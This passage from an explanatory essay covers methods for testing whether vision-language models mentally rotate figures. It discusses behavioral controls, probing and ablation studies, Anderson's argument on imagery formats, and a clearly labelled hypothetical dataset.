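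A more informative test would supply only part of the transformation. For two cube figures 120 degrees apart, the experimenter could add a picture of the first figure turned 60 degrees toward the second. A model that turns an image in small steps could start from the new picture, so the item should become about as easy as a 60-degree one. The picture should not make the item easier for a model that calculates with coordinates. As a control, other items would include a picture turned 60 degrees the wrong way, which is no closer to the second figure than the original.

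This test is only a proposal. Its weakness is that a model that judges by overall resemblance would also benefit from the halfway picture, because it looks more like the second figure. Mirror-image pairs would help detect this, as in an ordinary rotation test, because the halfway picture could lead such a model to answer "same" for those too.

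## Checking a behavioral result against the model's internal activity

The tests so far vary a model's input and measure its output. With an open model, a researcher can also record and change the network's internal activity while the model runs. A probe shows whether that activity contains information about an angle, and an ablation shows whether the model's answers depend on that information.

They are most useful in this order:

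1. Find an effect of angle on behavior, such as a decision margin that changes as the angular disparity grows.
2. Look for internal activity that tracks the angle.
3. Remove that activity and measure the curve again.
4. Make an equally large change in an unrelated direction, and compare the results.

The behavioral effect comes first because a network contains much information that never affects its answers. A researcher who starts with the probe will probably find something, but may have no behavioral curve to test with an ablation.

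### Reading out a rotation

In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) probed image encoders with no language model attached. Among them, Google's ViT learned to classify labeled photographs, and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned, without labels or captions, to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same picture.

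The researchers made 20,000 pairs of pictures for each of seven sets of items. Two sets showed block figures like Shepard and Metzler's, three showed strings of letters or invented symbols, and two showed realistic fruit on a table. In half of the pairs, one picture was mirrored as well as rotated. At every layer, the researchers trained a small network, or probe, to use the encoder's activity to predict the answer to the test, which is whether one picture was mirrored, rather than the angle of rotation.

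| Items | Where the probe could tell rotated from mirrored |
|---|---|
| Block figures, both views from the same height | Every encoder at some layer, usually a middle one |
| Block figures, any two viewpoints | Only the largest DINOv3, around layer 18 |
| Letters and symbols | Earlier layers of every encoder, but final layers only in CLIP and DINOv3 |
| Fruit | Early and middle layers, with most encoders except DINOv3 losing it towards the end |

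A vision-language model that uses only the last layers of its encoder may therefore miss geometric information available in the middle layers. Mason and colleagues suggest that ViT did worst because classifying photographs rewards an encoder for ignoring orientation.

Accuracy fell as the two viewpoints differed more, and on the fruit it also fell as more pieces hid one another. Mason and colleagues compare this with human response times, but the resemblance is loose. Shepard and Metzler plotted response time against angular disparity, whereas Mason and colleagues made the block figures harder by allowing a bigger difference in camera height and kept the horizontal turn random in every version.

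They also turned one block figure through a full circle and plotted the activity of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models at each angle. At layer 3 the points showed no clear order, but at layer 16 they formed a smooth circle that followed the angle. But the encoders received a new picture at every angle, so they didn't have to rotate the figure internally. Distances around the circle also correspond to differences in angle, whereas distances in an image-like format would correspond to distances between parts of the figure.

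A model may not use the information that a probe finds. In their study of products on a turntable, Wang and colleagues probed three open vision-language models for whether a turn was small, medium or large. They trained the probes on the same final activity from which each model produces its answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored between 15.4 and 31.5, 17 to 19 points higher than the models' own answers. As a check, they also trained probes on the image encoders using randomly assigned labels, and those probes scored slightly below chance.

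Wang and colleagues then trained a small decoder to estimate the rotation from an early layer of the image encoder and gave the estimate to the models as text. This raised average accuracy across their eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points, even though the encoder's activity already contained useful information about the rotation.

### Removing a direction

The activity at one token and one layer is a vector, *h*. A direction is another vector, *w*, of length 1, and the product *w · h* measures how far the activity extends along it. If that value rises and falls with the angle, the researcher can remove it in stages:

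h′ = h − α(w · h)w

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the activity has no component left along *w*. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), then α = 0.5 gives (1.5, 4) and α = 1 gives (0, 4). *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) applies this formula to models of simple artificial languages and passes the altered activity straight to the step that produces the output. To test whether a model uses an angle in its later computation, the researcher should alter an earlier layer and let the remaining layers run again.

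Setting a value to zero can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models settle on a language to write in, avoids this by setting the value to its average.

Ablating one direction may also fail to remove the angle, because a position on a circle like the one in DINOv3 takes two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. If the ablation removes only the sine, the cosine still separates 0, 90 and 180 degrees. The researcher should therefore train a new probe after the ablation to check whether the angle can still be decoded.

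Removing an unrelated direction is a fair comparison only if it changes the activity by the same amount as removing the direction being tested. In a vector of 2,048 numbers, a random direction typically accounts for about 1/√2,048, or 2%, of the vector's length. If the angle direction accounts for 20%, removing it changes the activity about nine times as much as removing the random one, and may do more damage for that reason alone. *Steering the Language Axis* scales the random changes in its steering experiments to the same length as the targeted ones.

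Without this control, general damage to the model can look like a specific effect. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that random changes to a model's internal activity sometimes turned its "yes" into "no", or its count of one into zero, though they had to be larger than the targeted changes. The researchers therefore used only changes smaller than the size at which random ones began to alter answers. A rotation study needs a similar limit, because a model too damaged to compare the figures will also show a flat curve across rotation angles.

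### An angle direction in LLaVA-1.5-7B

*Mental Rotation or Pattern Matching?* (2026) combines a behavioral curve with an ablation. It tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023 that joins a CLIP encoder to a language model, on pairs of three-dimensional objects that were either the same or mirror images.

The model's decision margin varied systematically with the angle, mainly for rotated rather than mirrored items. The researchers then found a direction in the middle layers whose activity tracked both the angle and the model's behavior. As they removed more of that direction, the margin varied less with the angle.

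The difference between rotated and mirrored items resembles Shepard and Metzler's results. It is also some evidence against the simplest kind of pattern matching, because a tendency to answer "same" when two pictures look alike should affect the margin on mirrored pairs too.

The ablation provides stronger evidence than a probe because it changes the model's behavior. We would expect the gradual flattening if the model relied on the direction, but general damage can also increase gradually, so the result is only as strong as the comparison with random changes of equal size.

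Where the curve ends up also matters. Suppose a model's margin in favor of the right answer is 2.2 at 20 degrees and 0.4 at 160 degrees. The table shows some possible results of removing the angle direction.

| Margin at 20° | Margin at 160° | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.2 | The direction caused the extra difficulty of large turns |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | The direction shifted the answer with angle, but the model can still do the task without it |
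| 0 | 0 | The model can no longer tell the two answers apart, perhaps because of general damage |
| 2.2 | −1.0 | The model needed the angle to handle large turns |

One might expect the last row from a model that uses the angle to line up the two figures. Without the angle, it could still compare figures that were nearly aligned, but it would fail on large turns, so the curve would get steeper. A flatter curve fits more easily with a direction that pushes the answer one way or the other as the angle between the figures increases. It could also fit a rotation process if the direction encoded how much the figure had degraded during the rotation.

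*Mental Rotation or Pattern Matching?* appropriately concludes only that angle-sensitive activity contributes to the model's behavior on this task. It does not claim that the model performs human-like mental rotation.

### Telling a model to imagine something

Instructions to imagine an object also change a model's activity. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) had the vision-language model Gemma-3-27B produce a fixed sentence about a picture, such as "This is a photo of a zebra", while instructing it either to imagine a different object, such as an umbrella, or not to think about that object. The sentence was identical in both conditions, so its wording could not explain differences in activity.

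The researchers had found a direction for each of 150 concepts by recording the model's activity after a request like "Tell me about umbrella" and subtracting its average activity for unrelated words. In layers 37 to 61 of 62, the activity aligned more closely with the concept's direction under "imagine" than under "do not think" for 95% to 99% of concepts. For unrelated concepts, the figure was 35% to 59%. Both instructions named the concept, so mentioning it doesn't by itself explain the result.

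This experiment concerns what the model represents, not the format of the representation. The umbrella direction distinguishes umbrellas from other things, but it doesn't show where the handle is or which way up the umbrella is. A model that retrieved the sentence "an umbrella keeps off the rain" could produce the same result as one that formed something like a picture.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a similar effect with directions derived from pictures, where "imagine" came out ahead for 85% to 93% of concepts in layers 37 to 53. This may not be evidence of a visual format, because the picture and text directions grow more alike deeper in the network. The text direction closest to a picture direction belonged to the same concept only 4% of the time at layer 13 and 67% of the time at layer 53. By layer 53, the picture directions may mostly represent the kind of object.

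We could learn more about spatial imagery from the same design if the instructions varied the object's orientation, for example "imagine a mug with its handle on the left" and "imagine a mug with its handle on the right". A probe trained on pictures of mugs could then test whether the imagined orientation can be read from the model's internal activity. A positive result would not by itself show that the representation is image-like, because a description can also contain orientation.

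### One angle, two formats

A study passes every check if a probe reads the angle, removing the angle changes the curve, and equally large random changes do nothing. This shows that the model uses an angle, but it could be using it to turn a grid of dots or to rotate a list of coordinates. Both methods require the angle, so removing it would disable either one. Even a circle like the one in DINOv3 fits both formats, because its two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, are the ones used in the coordinate formula.

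A single system can also combine formats. The network in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* derives its symbolic descriptions of cube figures from a three-dimensional spatial code that it can rotate. Showing that such a network depended on an angle would not show that the whole process used one format.

### Catching a rotation halfway

Evidence of the intermediate steps would be stronger. On the small-step theory, a figure that turns through 120 degrees should pass through 40 and 80. To test this, a researcher could train a probe on pictures of a figure at known angles, then apply it while the model works out how the upright figure would look after the turn. The probe's readings might be 0, 40, 80 and 120 degrees over successive layers or reasoning tokens. A model that applied a rotation formula once would go directly from 0 to 120.

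A probe can indicate an intermediate angle that the model never represented. If 0 and 120 degrees are the points (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) on a circle, an equal mixture of the two is (0.25, 0.43), which lies at 60 degrees, so a network that gradually replaced the old orientation with the new one would seem to rotate the figure. But the mixture is only half as far from the center as a true 60-degree state, so researchers should check the distance as well as the direction. They can also compare the activity with the model's activity when it is given the figure at 60 degrees, much as Wang and colleagues did for strings turned upside down.

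The closest existing work is *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), which gave models text descriptions of a person turning left or right two to five times and seeing a different object in each direction. The models had to say what the person would see at the end. Probes decoded the direction and size of each turn with over 99% accuracy, as expected, since the text stated both. They were much less accurate at decoding which way the person was now facing, which the model had to work out. In the vision-language models, that information built up over about the first 20 layers and then faded.

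These orientations don't show that the model rotates in small steps, because the text already divided the movement into turns of 90 degrees or more, and any solver has to track the orientation after each turn. A test for small steps would check whether the model passes through 30 and 60 degrees during a single 90-degree turn.

The researcher could also alter an intermediate state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does this with a model that reads a series of moves and reports the state after each, to test whether the model continues from the altered state according to the task's rules. In a rotation test, suppose that the model's internal activity corresponds to 60 degrees of a 120-degree turn and the researcher changes it to correspond to 90. If the model still adds the remaining 60 degrees, its answer should match a figure turned by 150. If the answer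 doesn't change, the model probably wasn't using the intermediate state.

Even this would not rule out a descriptive format in which the system recalculates a list of coordinates a few degrees at a time. To rule that out, the researcher would need to find activity that represents a particular place, regardless of which part of the figure is there. Suppose that removing some of the activity makes the model lose the canopy of an imagined umbrella. If the format is a grid, removing the same activity after the model imagines the umbrella upside down should make it lose the handle, which now occupies that place. With a list that has a fixed entry for each part, the model would still lose the canopy.

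## What a pattern of results does and does not show

Researchers can check internal activity only in open models, so for many models they have only behavioral evidence. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior alone cannot reveal whether a system uses an image-like or a descriptive format. An experiment always tests a format together with the processes that operate on it, and a different format can produce the same behavior if its processes make up for the difference.

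### Anderson's argument and its conditions

Anderson described a mental system as a format plus three kinds of process. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus into an internal representation, transformation (T) turns one internal representation into another, and decoding (D) turns an internal representation into a response. In a rotation task, E might store a drawing as a grid, T might turn the grid by a few degrees, and D might produce the answer "same".

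Suppose a second system stores descriptions instead of grids, and a rule f translates every grid into a description. The second system can copy the first by using the processes below, where *s* is a stimulus, *x* is a description, and f⁻¹ translates descriptions back into grids.

```
encode:      E*(s) = f(E(s))
transform:   T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))
respond:     D*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))
```

The second system transforms a description by translating it into a grid, doing what the first system would do, and translating the result back. It goes through a matching series of states and gives the same answers.

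The argument has two conditions. First, f must give different grids different descriptions, and a computer must be able to translate in both directions. Anderson called this the preservation of internal distinctions. A description without sizes would fail, because it would be the same for a balloon on a long string and a balloon on a short one. Experiments can therefore rule out a description that omits information the system demonstrably uses, but not a complete description.

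Second, for the second system to match response times as well as answers, each of its transformations has to take as long as its counterpart in the first. Translating back and forth is extra work, so the second system must do it quickly enough to fit within that time. Anderson thought nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out.

In practice, the second system can often skip the translation. In Anderson's example, people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. In the image version, the system stores an R as a grid of ones and zeros and repeatedly turns the grid by a small angle until the R is upright. In the descriptive version, it stores the R's line segments, their lengths, the angles between them, and a set of angles that give the letter's orientation. Only the orientation angles have to change during a rotation. If the system changes them a few degrees at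 a time, it takes longer on letters further from upright, as the image version does.

Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that there is no reason for a description to change gradually. Reversing every relation, so that left becomes right and up becomes down, gives a half turn in one step, whereas a 45-degree turn requires more complicated substitutions. Anderson replied that there is no reason for an image to turn gradually either, since a computer simulation could turn one by 180 degrees with no more computation than by 1 degree. In 1979, Kosslyn and colleagues gave practical reasons for turning an image in small steps, such as being able to check for a match after each one. But a system that changes a description could take small steps for the same reason.

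### A slope without an image

A short program can illustrate Anderson's point. It stores two flat figures as lists of corner coordinates. To compare them, it turns two copies of the first figure in opposite directions, so it finds a match by the shorter route.

```
make two copies of the first list, A and B
set the number of turns to 0
repeat:
    if A or B matches the second list, answer "same"
    if the number of turns is 18, answer "different"
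    turn every point in A by 10° clockwise
    turn every point in B by 10° counterclockwise
    add 1 to the number of turns
```

A pair 60 degrees apart takes 6 turns, and a pair 120 degrees apart takes 12. If each turn takes a sixth of a second and everything else takes one second, the program answers in two and three seconds, like a person who rotates an image at 60 degrees per second. A mirror pair takes all 18 turns, or four seconds. Shepard and Metzler's participants averaged 3.8 seconds on their "different" pairs. So a program with no image can roughly reproduce both results.

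An image-like format does not guarantee a slope. Suppose a system stores a figure on a grid of 100 by 100 cells and knows how far to turn it. For each cell of the new grid, the system works out which cell of the old grid would land there and copies its content. This takes 10,000 copies whether the turn is 10 degrees or 170.

| Format | Turns in 10-degree steps | Turns in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| List of coordinates | 6 steps for 60°, 12 for 120° | The same work at any angle |
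| Grid of cells | 6 steps for 60°, 12 for 120° | The same work at any angle |

The slope depends on the process, not the format, but the two formats might still lead to different errors. Each time a system rotates a grid, it has to move points into the nearest cells, so over many small steps a figure loses detail that a list of precise coordinates would mostly keep. To match the grid's errors, the coordinate program would have to round its numbers to the same cells at every step. A programmer could easily add this rounding, but it would be odd in a system without a grid.

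### Replies to Anderson

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusions. He rejected the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories, and argued that different formats can lead to qualitatively different performance. Pylyshyn also disagreed with Anderson, who answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

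According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most observers eventually decided that Anderson's result was not especially important. It looks like a case of the familiar problem in the philosophy of science that any theory can fit any evidence if its supporters can add any assumptions they like. With AI models, however, the added assumption can be quite plausible, because a reasoning model may well write down coordinates and rotate them a few degrees at a time.

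#### Simplicity and efficiency

If two theories fit the results equally well, we might prefer the simpler one. Anderson accepted this but thought that simplicity could show at most how many formats a system has. A single format is the simplest explanation if people remember and compare pictures and words according to the same laws, and two formats become more likely if the laws differ. Neither result would show that a format is pictorial.

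Anderson also considered efficiency, which instead favored having several formats. The programming language INTERLISP had lists, arrays and strings because each suits a different kind of data. By analogy, he found it compelling that people would have separate formats for spatial, verbal and abstract information.

We also can't assume that a mind uses the most efficient procedure. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller gives the example of a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg. People saw a list of up to six digits and then decided whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. Apparently they went through the whole list even after finding the digit.

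These criteria are probably even weaker for neural networks. Training improves a network's outputs but does not necessarily produce a simple procedure. A full pass also takes the same computation even if the network reaches its answer in an early layer. Efficiency matters more for written reasoning, where every extra token takes more computation.

#### Evidence about the processes

Finding out which processes a system can use can also narrow the possibilities. Buller calls two programs weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also correspond one to one and occur in the same order.

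The 10-degree program and a program that applies one rotation formula are only weakly equivalent, so evidence about intermediate states can distinguish them. But the 10-degree program is strongly equivalent to one that turns a grid in 10-degree steps, as long as each grid corresponds to a different list, so the same evidence can't distinguish those two.

Researchers know much more about how a network works than Anderson could assume about the brain, so they have less freedom to choose convenient timings. Suppose a 32-layer network has to answer without writing any reasoning, and each translation between formats and each 10-degree turn needs one layer. Translating back, turning and translating again would take three layers per step, or 36 for a 120-degree rotation, which is more than the network has. Turning a list of coordinates directly would take only 12. The network's depth would therefore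 rule out the roundabout copy of an image process but not the direct one.

Anderson accepted that some physiological evidence could settle the question. He thought that if scientists observed a grid on the brain's surface that matched a picture of an object, it would be unreasonable to doubt that the brain contained such a grid. Researchers can record every number in a network, but they need a decoder to find out what the numbers represent. A powerful decoder could turn a list of coordinates into a picture, just as f⁻¹ does. So reconstructing a picture from a model's activity is not enough to show that the model used one.

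#### Complexity and strategy

A more indirect test varies the number of parts in a figure. A system that updates a list one entry at a time should take longer to rotate a complex figure than a simple one, whereas a system that uses a grid should take the same time for both because the number of cells is fixed. In 1976, Lynn Cooper and Peter Podgorny tested people with polygons of 6 to 24 points and found that complexity had no effect on recognition time.

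Anderson pointed out that the wrong answers for the more complex polygons had more points out of place, so people could detect a difference while checking a smaller share of the points. In an adapted test, the wrong answers should differ from the original by the same number of points at every level of complexity. Even then, finding no effect of complexity would rule out only lists that the system updates one entry at a time, and a network can update many entries at once.

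A slope is also more informative about a system if the system has to take small steps. Pylyshyn distinguishes effects of a person's knowledge and goals from effects of the cognitive architecture, the part of the mind that does not directly change when knowledge and goals do. A researcher could test for this difference in a model by instructing it to use the rotation formula. If the slope disappeared, gradual turning would have been one strategy among several. If the slope remained even though the model could use the formula correctly in other problems, the slope would be more likely to reflect a fixed limit, though that limit could apply to either format.

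### A few large turns instead of many small ones

Processes other than small steps can also produce a slope. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues had people in virtual reality compare pairs of cube figures that were 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees apart. In one version, people could turn one figure with a thumbstick, but it vanished while it turned, so they couldn't see the orientations in between.

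Response times rose with angle whether or not people could turn the figure, although with the thumbstick, times were about the same at 120 and 180 degrees. People averaged only 1.05 turns per pair, and fewer than two even at 180 degrees. They usually stopped turning when the figures were within 45 degrees of each other, then answered quickly. Khazoum and colleagues concluded that people turn objects in a few large jumps, using a rough description to decide which way to turn them.

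One neural network for mental rotation has three parts. The first converts a picture into a three-dimensional spatial code, which the system can turn by any angle in one operation. The second describes the figure as nine moves from cube to cube, such as "up" or "left". This description stays the same within a 90-degree range of viewpoints and changes at the boundary. The third part compares two descriptions and either outputs an answer or triggers a turn of the spatial code by 90 or 180 degrees, after which the system describes the figure again.

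The network answered 96.1% of the pairs correctly. People answered 91.1% correctly without the thumbstick and 95.3% with it. The network made an average of 0.00 turns at 0 degrees, 0.71 at 60 degrees, and 1.03 at both 120 and 180 degrees.

If the boundaries are exactly 90 degrees apart and the starting views are random, a boundary separates the two figures in a third of pairs when they are 30 degrees apart, in two thirds at 60 degrees, and in all pairs from 90 degrees onwards. The average number of turns therefore rises linearly up to 90 degrees, although each pair in that range takes either no turn or one.

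Khazoum and colleagues describe the predicted response times as approximately linear from 0 to 120 degrees, which is generous because the first 60 degrees add 0.71 turns and the next 60 add only 0.32. Their network also can't explain why people without the thumbstick took longer at 180 degrees than at 120. Shepard and Metzler, who tested ten angles, found no reliable departure from a straight line up to 180 degrees. Khazoum and colleagues suggest that a larger turn might take the brain more time, but that would reintroduce gradual rotation into the explanation.

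The other analyses give little support to the account as an explanation of response times. Among pairs at the same angle, people who made more turns did not reliably take longer. When the researchers trained the comparison part to answer without any turns, it was 97.0% accurate, so the system did not need to rotate anything. Turns helped only when the researchers reduced that part to one layer, raising accuracy from 86.2% to 96.1%.

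The slope also doesn't show whether the spatial code is needed. Khazoum and colleagues acknowledge that the turns could have worked directly on the descriptions.

A reasoning model's average token counts might look much the same whether it works through a rotation in small steps or large jumps, but the distribution of counts would help distinguish the two. Small steps should add tokens to nearly every 60-degree item, while large jumps should split these items into two groups, one taking as few tokens as aligned pairs and the other about as many as 120-degree pairs.

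### People who report no mental images

People report different strategies for mental rotation. According to Nautilus' *When Logic Beats Imagination* (2024), Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson gave rotation tasks to people with aphantasia and people with ordinary imagery. In one task, participants compared figures made of cubes. In another, they judged which hand of a rotated stick figure held a shape. The people with aphantasia were slightly slower but more accurate on average.

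Most people with ordinary imagery reported turning the object in their minds. Most of those with aphantasia said they used rules, such as that a stick figure seen from behind has its right hand on the viewer's right. If these reports are accurate, people can do well on a standard rotation test without picturing anything, so a high score is weak evidence of an image-like format.

People who take more care are often both slower and more accurate, so the lower speed doesn't show that the two groups used different processes. Nautilus reports that the fastest people with aphantasia were also the most accurate, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off between speed and accuracy. But the fastest people might just have been the most skilled.

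A defender of imagery can reply that people with aphantasia lack only the conscious experience of images and may still use unconscious ones, a possibility that Brogaard and Gatzia (2017) review in *Unconscious Imagination and the Mental Imagery Debate*. Or they may have spatial imagery, which would let them rotate an arrangement of cubes without picturing its surfaces.

This reply is hard to test with behavior alone, since an unconscious image and a set of rules could produce the same answers. A slope in the response times of people with aphantasia would fit unconscious images, but by Anderson's argument it would also fit a description that changes in small steps.

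Anderson warned against inferring a format from what people say about their experience. If someone says that their mind is swarming with ideas, nobody concludes that it contains a representation of a swarm. Whether people report having images or not, their reports do not settle whether the underlying format is image-like. A model's statement that it is "picturing the figure turning" is even weaker evidence, because the model learned from text in which people describe doing that.

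### Rival explanations for each pattern

Anderson did not conclude that experiments are useless. Many theories make different predictions, and a result that refutes one theory also refutes every equivalent theory. For each common pattern, the table gives the main explanations and the control result each predicts.

| Pattern | Possible explanation | Control and expected result |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy at every angle | The model remembers the figures or spots a distinctive feature | Use new figures with mirror images as wrong answers. Accuracy drops. |
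| | It calculates with coordinates in writing | Compare 90° with an awkward angle such as 37°. It writes less at 90°. |
| | It turns the figure accurately in small steps | Add a picture of the figure turned halfway. It writes less. |
| Accuracy falls with angle | Each small step adds some error | Tilt both figures. Accuracy depends on the angle between them. |
| | Upright figures are more familiar | Tilt both figures. Accuracy depends on each figure's tilt. |
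| | The model answers "same" when pictures look alike | Score mirror pairs separately. Their accuracy rises with angle. |
| Reasoning tokens rise with angle | Larger turns take more steps | Limit the reasoning. Accuracy falls most at large angles. |
| | Failed attempts are longer | Count only correct answers. The slope shrinks. |
| | The model imitates published human results | Tell it falsely that people answer faster after larger turns. The slope shrinks or reverses. |
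| Flat curve | The model turns the figure in one pass | Make the wrong answers more similar. Accuracy falls about equally at every angle. |
| | The items are all too easy or too hard | Change their difficulty. An effect of angle appears. |
| | The effect is too small to change the answers | Measure the decision margin. It varies with angle. |
| Failure at every angle | The model misreads the pictures | Ask where the parts are. It gets these questions wrong. |
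| | It can't tell a figure from its mirror image | Use pairs that are already aligned. It still fails. |
| | It can't carry out the rotation | Run both checks above. It passes them but fails on turned pairs. |

More than one explanation can be correct. A model might do worse both because tilted letters are unfamiliar and because the angle between the two letters is large. Tilting both letters would then reveal two separate effects.

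Some controls, such as the halfway picture and the false instruction, provide weak evidence by themselves. They are more convincing together, particularly if they test different parts of the same explanation.

High accuracy on new, well-controlled items shows that a model can do the task. The other patterns can show which items are difficult for it and sometimes why. But none of the controls in the table can show whether the model represents an image as a list or a grid if it rotates both in the same way.

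### Judging a hypothetical dataset

Suppose a researcher tests a vision-language model that reasons in writing. The researcher generates new figures of ten cubes and makes 400 "same" pairs and 400 mirror pairs at each of five angles, tilting both figures in each pair by varying amounts. All the results in this example are invented.

| Angle between figures | "Same" pairs correct | Mirror pairs correct | Mean tokens on correct "same" answers |
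|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 96% | 94% | 310 |
| 40° | 93% | 92% | 390 |
| 80° | 91% | 90% | 470 |
| 120° | 88% | 89% | 560 |
| 160° | 86% | 87% | 640 |

The model can clearly do the task, since guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on "same" pairs falls by 10 points between 0 and 160 degrees (95% interval about ±4 points), so the decline is unlikely to be noise. Accuracy on mirror pairs also falls, which would not happen if the model just answered "same" whenever two pictures looked alike.

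Suppose also that tilting both figures, while keeping the angle between them the same, makes no difference to accuracy or token count. Then familiarity with certain orientations can't explain the results.

The token count rises by about 2.1 per degree. The table includes only correct answers, so the rise doesn't come from long failed attempts. The count keeps rising beyond 90 degrees, and the counts at each angle form a single group, so one large jump between viewpoints is unlikely.

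The researcher then runs three more controls:

- With a limit of 450 tokens, accuracy on "same" pairs stays at 95% at 0 degrees but falls to 55% at 160. The model therefore seems to need the extra reasoning for large turns, and isn't just writing more about them.
- When the instructions claim that people answer faster after larger turns, the slope is still 2.0 tokens per degree. This counts against imitation, though only weakly.
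- With figures of 16 cubes, the model writes about 120 more tokens at every angle, but the slope is 2.2. If it had been writing new coordinates for every cube at every step, the slope should have risen to about 2.1 × 1.6, or 3.4.

The model appears to turn the figure gradually, and a more complex figure takes no more work per degree, but these results do not show that the model rotates a mental image. At least three accounts fit all of them. The model could be turning a grid in small steps. It could be updating a list of coordinates in small steps, calculating all the cubes at once inside its layers. Or it could be keeping one fixed description of the shape and changing only its orientation, as in Anderson's example of the letter R. An ablation that flattened the curve would not distinguish between these accounts, because all three processes use the angle.

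These results show at most that the model can compare unfamiliar figures across rotations and that it needs more written reasoning as the angle between them grows. It probably works through intermediate orientations, but the results don't show whether it represents the figure at each step as an image or as a description.
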